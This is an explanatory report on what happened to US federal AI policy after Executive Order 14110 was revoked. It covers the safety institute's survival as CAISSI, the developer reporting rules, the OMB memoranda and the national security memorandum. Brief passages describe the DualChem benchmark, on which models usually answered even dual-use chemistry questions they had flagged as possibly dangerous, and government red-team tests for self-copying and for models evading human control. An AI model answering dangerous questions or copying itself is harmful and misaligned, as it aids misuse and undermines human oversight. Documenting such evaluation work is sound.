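# Federal AI policy under a change of administration: what happens to safety institutes, risk frameworks, export controls and international cooperation when executive orders are reversed

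## What an executive order can do, and what revoking one undoes

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. President Joe Biden signed one on artificial intelligence (AI), Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. But the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that people associate with Biden's order, is still open. It is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

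The institute outlived the order because Department of Commerce officials had set it up under powers the department already held, and revoking the order did not affect those powers. Much of what happened to federal AI policy after January 2025 follows from the legal form that Biden's officials had given each part of it.

### The agencies, and what they test

Five parts of the government come up again and again in this history:

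- The Department of Commerce promotes American business. It houses both the institute and the office that controls exports.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), inside Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute is part of NIST.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also inside Commerce, decides which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country, advanced AI chips among them.
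- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, prepares the president's budget and sends other agencies memoranda, including on how they may use and buy AI.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's electronic intelligence service. Since June 2026 its director has had the job of deciding which AI models have strong enough hacking abilities to need special handling.

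The institute works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers use to compare models.

DualChem, which Scale AI built with the institute, is a recent example. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they had flagged as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested.

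### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that lawyers accept the power as part of the office. Each order must still rest on either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a power that Congress has given the president by statute.

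Orders on military and foreign affairs often draw on the president's constitutional powers. Harry Truman, for example, desegregated the armed forces in 1948 as commander in chief. Domestic orders mostly rest on statutes, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials and require companies to fill national defence contracts first. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. Biden used it in the AI order to collect information from frontier developers, which some Republicans in Congress called a misuse of the law.

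An order that rests on neither a statute nor the Constitution fails in court. In 1952 Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out what became the standard test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against the will of Congress.

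Executive orders mainly bind officials and agencies. In autumn 2026, for example, Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced with "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) shows, from internal documents and recordings, NASA managers hurrying to change the agency's communications and digital systems. Private companies can still say "AI". To make a company do something, the president needs a statute that covers companies, and usually an agency that will write a regulation under it.

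The limits appear in the closing clauses, which lawyers copy from order to order. Trump's AI order of 23 January 2025, Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) printed, has the same ones as the order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They look like padding, but they do real work:

- Nothing in the order affects "the authority granted by law" to an agency. The powers that Congress gave the agency are the same size before and after the president signs. This is what "standing authority" means.
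- Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". Where the order and a statute conflict, the statute wins. An official whom the president has told to scrap a regulation still has to go through the procedure for scrapping one.
- Everything is "subject to the availability of appropriations". An order contains no money, and Congress can refuse to supply any. Between 1997 and 2009 Congress repeatedly barred spending on a personnel office that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for by order in 1943.
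- The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency ignores the order, an outsider cannot use it to sue. Someone whom the agency harms while obeying the order can still sue on the ground that the agency broke a statute or the Constitution.

Presidents also issue memoranda and proclamations. The Justice Department's view is that the label makes no difference to the legal effect.

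### What ends on the day, and what does not

A valid executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office. In a briefing for Congress, Wilhelm quotes a counsellor to George W. Bush as saying that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" one of Bush's orders. A new president can repeal an order simply by signing another, and does not have to give notice, explain the decision or hold a hearing.

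Presidents have issued and revoked some orders this way for decades. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama removed it again in 2009. Congress can stop the cycle by codifying an order, which means writing its terms into a statute. It codified a set of sanctions on Russia, so a president who wants to lift them must now follow the procedure in the statute.

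When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, agencies' obligation to complete its unfinished tasks ended immediately. The reports and guides they had already published stayed published. Within days, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) judged in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* that the immediate impact was limited. It expected career staff to stop taking on new work, wind down whatever the new administration disliked, and resume the rest once it was approved.

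Actions that agencies had already taken under the revoked order had to be dealt with separately. Trump's January 2025 order told White House advisers to review all of them, and told agency heads to "suspend, revise, or rescind" any that conflicted with the new policy, or to propose doing so. It included the option to propose because an agency usually cannot cancel a regulation without first proposing the cancellation. In the meantime, agencies were to grant every exemption that the old rules allowed.

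A regulation already in force therefore stays in force, but a proposed one can be stopped. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models on American hardware. That September, BIS proposed that frontier developers report their training plans and safety test results. Neither rule was final when Biden left office, and Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped both. A new administration can also pull back a finished rule that has not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. This is harder after publication, because courts generally treat even a delay in a rule's starting date as a change that needs its own rulemaking (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*).

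Memoranda are much easier to change. Trump gave the OMB director 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and OMB did not have to consult the public.

Commerce announced the institute the day after Biden signed the AI order, which is why people link the two, but ARI noted that the institute's staff could carry on until Trump directed the department otherwise. The institute is still vulnerable because a Commerce Secretary created it under standing authority, so a later one can rename it, close it, or leave it without staff and money. It still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

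Contracts and voluntary agreements follow their own terms. Scale and the institute announced their research agreement in February 2025, and it produced DualChem 20 months later, after the institute had changed its name twice. Biden's officials also negotiated safety promises with sixteen AI companies. Trump could not cancel these by revoking an order, because the companies had made them, but no agency could enforce them either.

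### Why repealing a regulation takes longer

Most federal regulations go through the process in the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones, publishes a final rule with its reasons, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Because the act defines "rule making" to include repealing a rule, the agency has to repeat the process to repeal one.

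The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions. It does cover the agencies that carry out a presidential order, as Valerie Brannon stressed in the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018). So a president can revoke an order immediately, but an agency may need a year or more to remove a regulation it issued under that order.

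An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, though courts read that exception narrowly. Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function are exempt from the whole procedure. BIS's export controls involve both, so the procedure constrains chip rules less than rules on most other subjects.

An agency that follows every step can still lose in court, and three Supreme Court cases set out what judges look for.

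In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that repealing a rule has to meet the same standard as issuing a new one. A federal agency under the Reagan administration had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of cars and drivers could permanently detach most of them. The Court found the repeal inadequate because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags.

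*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose when the broadcasting regulator began to penalise isolated swear words that it had previously let pass. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain the change in more detail if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

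In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court voted five to four to block the first Trump administration from ending DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation people who had come to the country unlawfully as children. It found that the department had failed to consider how far those people had built their studies and careers around the programme. The department could still end DACA if it considered this first.

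The DACA case also shows that memoranda cannot always be changed at will, because officials had both created and ended that programme by memorandum. OMB's AI memoranda, however, govern how agencies run their own systems and provide no comparable benefit, so a challenger would find it much harder to show reliance.

When Bowers and Sheffner wrote, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Revesz (2025), who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, counts the decision among the growing obstacles to federal rules, along with lawsuits by state attorneys general from the opposing party. The decision can also hinder repeals, because an agency that drops a rule on the ground that the statute never allowed it must now persuade a judge who owes its reading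 no deference.

Congress has a faster way to overturn new rules, which agencies must report to it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) describes the special procedure for doing so. The Senate limits debate to ten hours, so a minority cannot block the vote with a filibuster, and the president then signs the repeal. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts 42 rules repealed by December 2025, 38 of them during Trump's two presidencies.

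### The instruments compared

The speeds below are rough, and a lawsuit can stretch any of them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Any later president; Congress, unless the power belongs to the president alone; a court, if the order lacks legal authority | The same day, by signature |
| OMB memorandum | The OMB director | The OMB director, usually on the president's instruction | Days to a few months |
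| Agency action (founding an office, publishing guidance) | An agency head, under an existing statute | The same agency; Congress, by refusing money | Days to months; longer if people rely on it |
| Regulation | An agency, usually after public comment | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; a court | Often a year or more; weeks or months if Congress uses the fast track |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by another statute; a court, if it is unconstitutional | As long as a new law takes, often many years |
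| Appropriation | Congress, usually every year | Congress, by not renewing it | Usually at the end of the budget year |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company | Either side, within the terms | At once for a bare promise; otherwise as the terms provide |

The Supreme Court has several times treated a spending law that mentioned an executive order as Congress's approval of the president's action, which gave the order a legal basis it may have lacked at first.

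One policy can also span several rows. Trump's June 2026 order told agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models before release. The text rules out using that section to require a licence. The scheme thus combines two of the quickest instruments to undo: an executive order that a later president could revoke in a day and a voluntary arrangement that a developer can decline to join.

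## 2019 to January 2025: the federal AI policy that Biden left

Trump signed the first executive order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), in February 2019. He told agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, to favour AI projects when allocating time on government supercomputers, and to train workers. He did not set a funding amount. He gave OMB 180 days to write a memorandum on regulating AI, including ways to reduce barriers to its use, and gave NIST the same time to plan the government's part in setting technical standards.

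In December 2020, seven weeks before leaving office, Trump signed a second order, this one on the government's own use of AI. Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI systems be "safe, secure, and resilient" and that experts be able to understand how the systems reached their results. Each agency also had to publish a yearly inventory of its uses of AI and fix or retire any system that broke the principles. Military and intelligence systems were exempt.

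Agencies were slow to comply. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of both orders, according to HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Only 12% of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the AI plans it called for.

Biden kept both orders. His own AI order defined part of the job of an agency's chief AI officer by citing a section of Trump's 2020 order. ARI noted that Michael Kratsios, Trump's 2025 nominee for science adviser, had helped write an order that Biden's built on.

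### What Congress had put into law

Some of this early policy was statute. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. His objections were to other parts of the bill. The act gave NIST lasting duties on AI, including supporting technical standards for trustworthy AI and for testing systems for bias. It also allowed NIST's director to sign research agreements with companies, a power that later mattered for the AI Safety Institute.

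The act also gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, and FedScoop traced it to that requirement. The framework originated with Congress and came out nine months before Biden's AI order, though it is often associated with him. Biden used the act's definition of AI in 2023, and Trump used it again in his AI order of January 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

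Two more statutes dealt with the government's own AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance to agencies, so OMB needs some memorandum on the subject whoever is president. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed OMB to consider the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order when writing that guidance. It also made the yearly inventories a statutory requirement.

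Two years after an executive order required the inventories, a statute required them too. The statute also required OMB to consider the order's principles, but not to adopt them, and a president could still cancel the order itself.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in it, on subjects from visas to classroom software. Most of its safety and risk policy was in four parts.

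The first was testing guidance. NIST had 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, advice on developing models securely, and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking and biology. Following this guidance was voluntary for companies. The Department of Energy had to build its own tests of whether models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

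The second part required reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models, under the Defense Production Act.

The third concerned cloud computing. A foreign group that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them from an American cloud company, so Biden told Commerce to propose two rules. One would require cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The other would require them to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The legal basis was a law on economic emergencies. Barack Obama declared the emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, Trump extended it to cloud services on his last full day in office in January 2021, and Biden added AI training.

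The last part covered the government's own use of AI. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to follow minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards included checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI on their case, and letting them appeal to a human. Biden also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. In March 2024, OMB issued its memorandum on using AI, and that autumn it issued one on buying it.

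Biden's order also used federal funding to influence private DNA suppliers. A person with a dangerous genetic sequence, perhaps one designed with AI, needs a supplier to make the DNA. White House officials wrote a screening framework for suppliers, and agencies planned to require anyone with federal research funding to buy only from those that followed it. Joining was voluntary, but suppliers that didn't would lose federally funded customers.

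### Which models developers had to report

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its capabilities, as a large, general-purpose model that posed a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, the order used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in until Commerce wrote better criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

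To see how much computing this is, take a company with 25,000 AI chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

- Together the chips do 25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations a second.
- Reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the training takes about 116 days.

The same chips would pass the biological threshold in 10^4 seconds, or less than three hours. Models of DNA and proteins are usually far smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed nearly all of them.

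Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum in practice. If each chip in the example had a maximum of 10^15, the cluster's maximum would be 2.5 × 10^19, a quarter of the threshold, so the company would have to report the model but not the cluster that trained it.

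### What the government collected

The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can supply the country's defence, and a 2012 order had passed that power to Commerce. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey would make them tell the government "every time they train a new large language model".

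Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy), and the results of their red-team tests. These included tests of whether a model could find software flaws, help someone make a biological weapon, or copy itself.

By October 2024 companies had sent in test results, training plans and details of their computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). How much they sent is unclear. BIS estimated in September that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so many of the answers probably concerned models that companies had not yet trained. Stanford's line-by-line tracker marked the requirement as "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to answer. The act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the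 president finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

A single survey goes out of date quickly. In September 2024, in the Federal Register (2024), BIS proposed to make the reports regular:

- Every quarter, companies would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions.
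- A company with nothing new would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.
- Clusters would count even if they were spread over several buildings. The order had covered only machines in a single data centre.
- BIS would deal with biological models in a separate survey.

BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them wealthy, and expected compliance to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is roughly the working time of two or three full-time employees.

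Public comment closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the election, and BIS never issued a final rule. Any later president could still tell BIS to send another survey under the same act.

### The AI Safety Institute's first year

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, while in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. Commerce had used its existing powers to set it up. The institute fit within NIST's duties under the 2020 act, and the director's power to sign research agreements let it work with companies. However, the act does not mention a safety institute or require companies to hand over their models.

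Raimondo named the institute's leaders in February 2024 and launched a consortium of outside companies and organisations the next day. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that year, a small sum compared with the cost of the models it was meant to test. In January 2025 the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, Bloomberg Law reported in *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It had recruited computer scientists and security experts from places such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

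The institute could not test a frontier model without the developer's help. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it examine their major new models before and after release. That autumn it ran the first tests jointly with Britain's AI Safety Institute, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. The two institutes looked mainly at what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development, and published their findings in November and December. The tests were voluntary, and the institute could not have blocked either release.

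In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI to give the institute a firmer place in the government. The White House described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter", and it made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. Members of both parties sponsored bills to establish the institute in statute, which would have been harder to cancel than a memorandum. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the idea, but Congress did not pass any of the bills before Biden left office.

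### How much of the order agencies carried out

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred in all, and on time. Stanford's researchers tried to confirm such claims from public evidence. They checked the requirements that were due within 90 and 180 days and that the White House had claimed as complete:

| Finding | Due within 90 days | Due within 180 days |
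|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 11 | 49 |
| In progress | 8 | 11 |
| Not confirmed | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 21 | 69 |

The confirmed share rose from 52% to 71%. Stanford HAI pointed out that only a few agencies published clear updates, so a requirement in the bottom row may still have been complete. The researchers last updated the tracker in June 2024, so it has no final figure for January 2025. The White House's figure is more recent, but officials were assessing their own work, and their lists included some actions that did not match anything in the order.

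*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Stanford HAI, 2025), published three days before Trump's inauguration, was a narrower check on how agencies had carried out OMB's instructions, with data up to October 2024. Of the 35 largest agencies, 86% had published either a plan for complying or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with 12% under Trump's 2019 order. Nearly all had named a chief AI officer.

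The new posts were often thinly resourced, though. About 89% of the chief AI officers that agencies had publicly named already had another senior job, such as chief information officer. Roughly two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for any money specifically for AI. The rest requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's work, excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million for its digital and AI office.

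Counting completed tasks also makes the order look stronger than it was. Biden had told Commerce only to propose the cloud rules, so the White House could count that task as done when Commerce published a proposal in January 2024, even though cloud companies never had to follow it. Much of the other completed work consisted of reports, guidance and pilot projects. Agencies quickly did what they could do alone, but little of it bound anyone outside the government.

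In his last weeks in office, Biden also signed an order to speed up construction of AI data centres on federal land, and BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, which regulated exports of advanced chips worldwide.

### The promise to repeal it

By then Trump had been promising to cancel the AI order for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he pledged to do it on "Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) promised in its July platform to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

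The second complaint had some basis in the order's text. Biden made "advancing equity and civil rights" one of the order's eight principles. He also told OMB to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory" output from the generative AI that agencies used. The instruction applied to the government's own tools and did not censor the public, but it involved officials in judging what a model should produce.

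The complaint about innovation came largely from investors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, objected to government scrutiny of models above the computing threshold and feared that America would "hamstring" itself while China moved ahead. Fortune (2024) reported that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had discussed the subject with Trump over dinner. J. D. Vance, Trump's running mate and a former venture capitalist, worried that early regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

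The reporting requirement is weak evidence for either man's concern. It covered at most 15 companies by BIS's estimate, took little of their time, and did not apply to small competitors. The men's concern makes more sense as a prediction about future regulation. Biden had told officials to make safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, mandatory where appropriate, and more companies would have crossed a fixed computing threshold as chips improved.

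Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Washington Examiner that Biden "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (*GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). This is unfair to most of the order, which gave instructions to agencies, but it fits the reporting requirement for developers better. There, Biden was checking the safety of commercial software under the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote during the Korean War to keep the military supplied.

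In place of the order, the platform offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It did not mention the AI Safety Institute or the developer reports, and the Trump campaign did not respond when Fortune asked for details.

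## January 2025: the revocation and the review that followed

Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump counted 78 of them in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is 59th on the list in the Federal Register, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

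Trump did not explain why he had included the AI order among those he revoked. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation. His only immediate instruction to agencies was to stop carrying out "radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). For three days, officials working on AI had no new instructions to replace the revoked ones.

The same order started two slower reviews. The White House's domestic and economic policy chiefs had to examine everything agencies had done under the 78 documents. The national security adviser had to examine all of Biden's national security memoranda, none of which was among the 78, and recommend by 6 March which ones to cancel. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Trump also left Biden's recent order on AI data centres in place for the time being.

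### The order of 23 January

Trump's second order, Executive Order 14179, dealt only with AI. He wrote in its opening paragraph that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but it contains no clause that revokes anything, and Biden's order had already gone. It gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which Trump released in July 2025. Section 5, in the Federal Register text, ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. It had four steps:

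1. Three White House advisers, responsible for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security, had to review every policy, regulation or other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. They could choose which agency heads to involve.
2. They had to pick out anything that was, or might be, an obstacle to the new policy.
3. The head of the agency responsible then had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.
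4. If an agency could not finish the change immediately, it had to grant every exemption that the old rules permitted until it could.

OMB's two memoranda on the government's own AI had a separate 60-day deadline, which fell on 24 March. The rest of the review had no deadline.

The test in the second step was loose. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. The advisers could decide that guidance on testing models for hacking ability failed the test because it burdened companies, or passed because it helped national security.

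The review was also limited to actions taken under Biden's order. NIST had published the AI RMF nine months before that order, and Commerce had founded the institute under its own powers, so on a strict reading section 5 covered neither. This gave them little protection, because the Commerce Secretary could change both without using section 5.

The exemptions in the fourth step applied to little, because the rules aimed at AI developers and cloud companies were still proposals. According to the White House, Biden's officials had listed a few finished regulations among the order's achievements, including one on discrimination by AI tools in health care. But that regulation implemented part of the Affordable Care Act, so it kept its legal basis when the AI order was revoked.

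Neither January order required the government to publish a list of the agency actions it rescinded, and Section 5 did not require the advisers to report their findings to the president. Trump later published a second list of cancelled Biden documents, but it covered only presidential actions. The results of the review have to be pieced together from what happened to each item.

### What ended and what continued

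| Item | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to BIS | Biden's instruction to use the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| BIS rule for quarterly reports | The same act, but only a proposal | Lapsed in practice; BIS never made it binding |
| Rules on foreign cloud customers | A law on economic emergencies, but only proposals | Stalled in Trump's freeze on new regulations |
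| The institute | Commerce's standing authority | Continued, under a new name from June 2025 |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | NIST's standing authority to write voluntary guidance | Stayed published |
| OMB memoranda on using and buying AI | OMB's authority over agencies, with some guidance required by statute | Rewritten in 2025 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | The National Science Foundation's power to support research | Continued |
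| National security memorandum of October 2024 | The president's own powers | Continued until Trump replaced it in June 2026 |

Developer reporting ended fastest because it depended on an instruction from the president. From 20 January, companies no longer had to submit their safety test results, the IAPP reported. However, BIS could still have surveyed companies again under the Defense Production Act if its new leaders had wanted to.

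Commerce's regulatory agenda still listed the rule for quarterly reports at the "final rule stage" eight months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is poor evidence that anyone was working on the rule, because dormant rules can stay on these agendas for years. It may have dropped off the agenda by 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the trade rules on a later agenda, does not include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules.

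NIST's finished guidance could stay on the agency's website without an order behind it, but its drafts were more at risk. The institute had recently asked for comments on a revised draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advises developers on preventing harmful uses of their models. NIST described the draft in its notice as a response to Biden's order. The revocation on 20 January ended the requirement to finish the document, though NIST could still do so under its own authority.

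The National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation started it under Biden's order, and by October 2024 it had supported more than 150 teams in 34 states. ARI thought the pilot might stop taking new projects while the new administration reviewed it. Instead, in their July 2025 plan (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), Trump's officials wanted the pilot to also help make large-scale computing easier for startups and academics to buy.

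### The memorandum that lasted until 2026

Biden's AI order had required his national security memorandum, known as NSM-25, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum therefore came within the section 5 review as well as the national security adviser's. Trump could have cancelled it with a signature on his first day. But before the inauguration, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that national security policy tends to change less than other policy under a new president. It also found parts of the memorandum consistent with the approach of Trump's first administration.

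Trump left Biden's national security memo on AI in force for more than 16 months, though this does not show that agencies followed it. He replaced it on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House justified the change in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) by saying that Biden's version had slowed AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

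Biden's officials issued a framework with NSM-25 that banned some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum safeguards. Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement had no such framework, and it is right about the text. The old safeguards ended when Trump signed the memorandum, before new ones had been written. He told agencies to respect civil liberties and gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems. That policy was to match the rules for other federal AI where appropriate.

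The change also took away the institute's "formal charter". The new memorandum does not mention the institute or Commerce, and it assigns the military and the intelligence agencies to write test methods for national security AI. The institute survived this too, because Commerce had founded it a year before NSM-25.

### The case for revoking the order

In the January 2025 order, Trump argued that Biden's policies were "barriers to American AI innovation". Supporters also argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond what Congress intended.

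Writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) concluded in *Executive Orders on AI* that Biden had exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act. The act lets a president put defence orders first, subsidise the production of essential goods and arrange agreements between companies to prepare for a crisis. Presidents have mostly used it for physical things in short supply, such as minerals in the 1950s and ventilators in 2020. Biden used it to collect information about software, partly because of harms that might never happen.

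Mehra also thought that Trump had misused the act in 2020 to keep meat plants open, and that Biden had misused it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production.

Mehra's argument is weaker against the power Biden used, which was the act's separate power to demand information, including for studies of American industry. She accepted that this power was a plausible basis for the reports, and BIS relied on it in its proposed rule in the Federal Register. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building the strongest models, how reliable those models were and how well companies protected them.

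Mehra also attributed some purposes to the reporting requirement that come from elsewhere in Biden's order. The passages she quoted about fraud, lost jobs and the labelling of AI content appear in the Federal Register in the order's opening sections, which cover the whole order. The reporting section has a narrower purpose, to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence.

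Part of the objection still holds. A study of industrial capacity would collect things like training plans and lists of computing clusters, but tests of whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a biological weapon have less to do with industrial capacity. BIS argued that it needed these results to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used AI. That is a reason for the government to want the information, but it relies on a less natural reading of a law about supply. Trump revoked the order before any court had decided the question.

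The complaint about innovation is harder to test. Agencies kept adopting AI under Biden's order, reporting more than 1,700 uses by the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Some of the increase may come from better counting, because OMB had expanded its reporting instructions. Agencies might also have adopted AI faster without the safeguards Biden required, as Trump's officials believed.

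### The case against

Opponents mainly worried that the government would know less about new models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had called this information "vital" for making sure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for hostile groups to misuse.

The institute's voluntary agreements replaced only part of this. In January 2025 they covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute tested models those companies had already built. The BIS rule would have given the government advance warning of large training runs across the industry, which no voluntary agreement did.

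The government lost little from the revocation in January 2025, because BIS had sent only one survey, a year earlier, and the regular reports had never begun. The revocation mostly removed the prospect of better information, just as companies were beginning to train models above the threshold.

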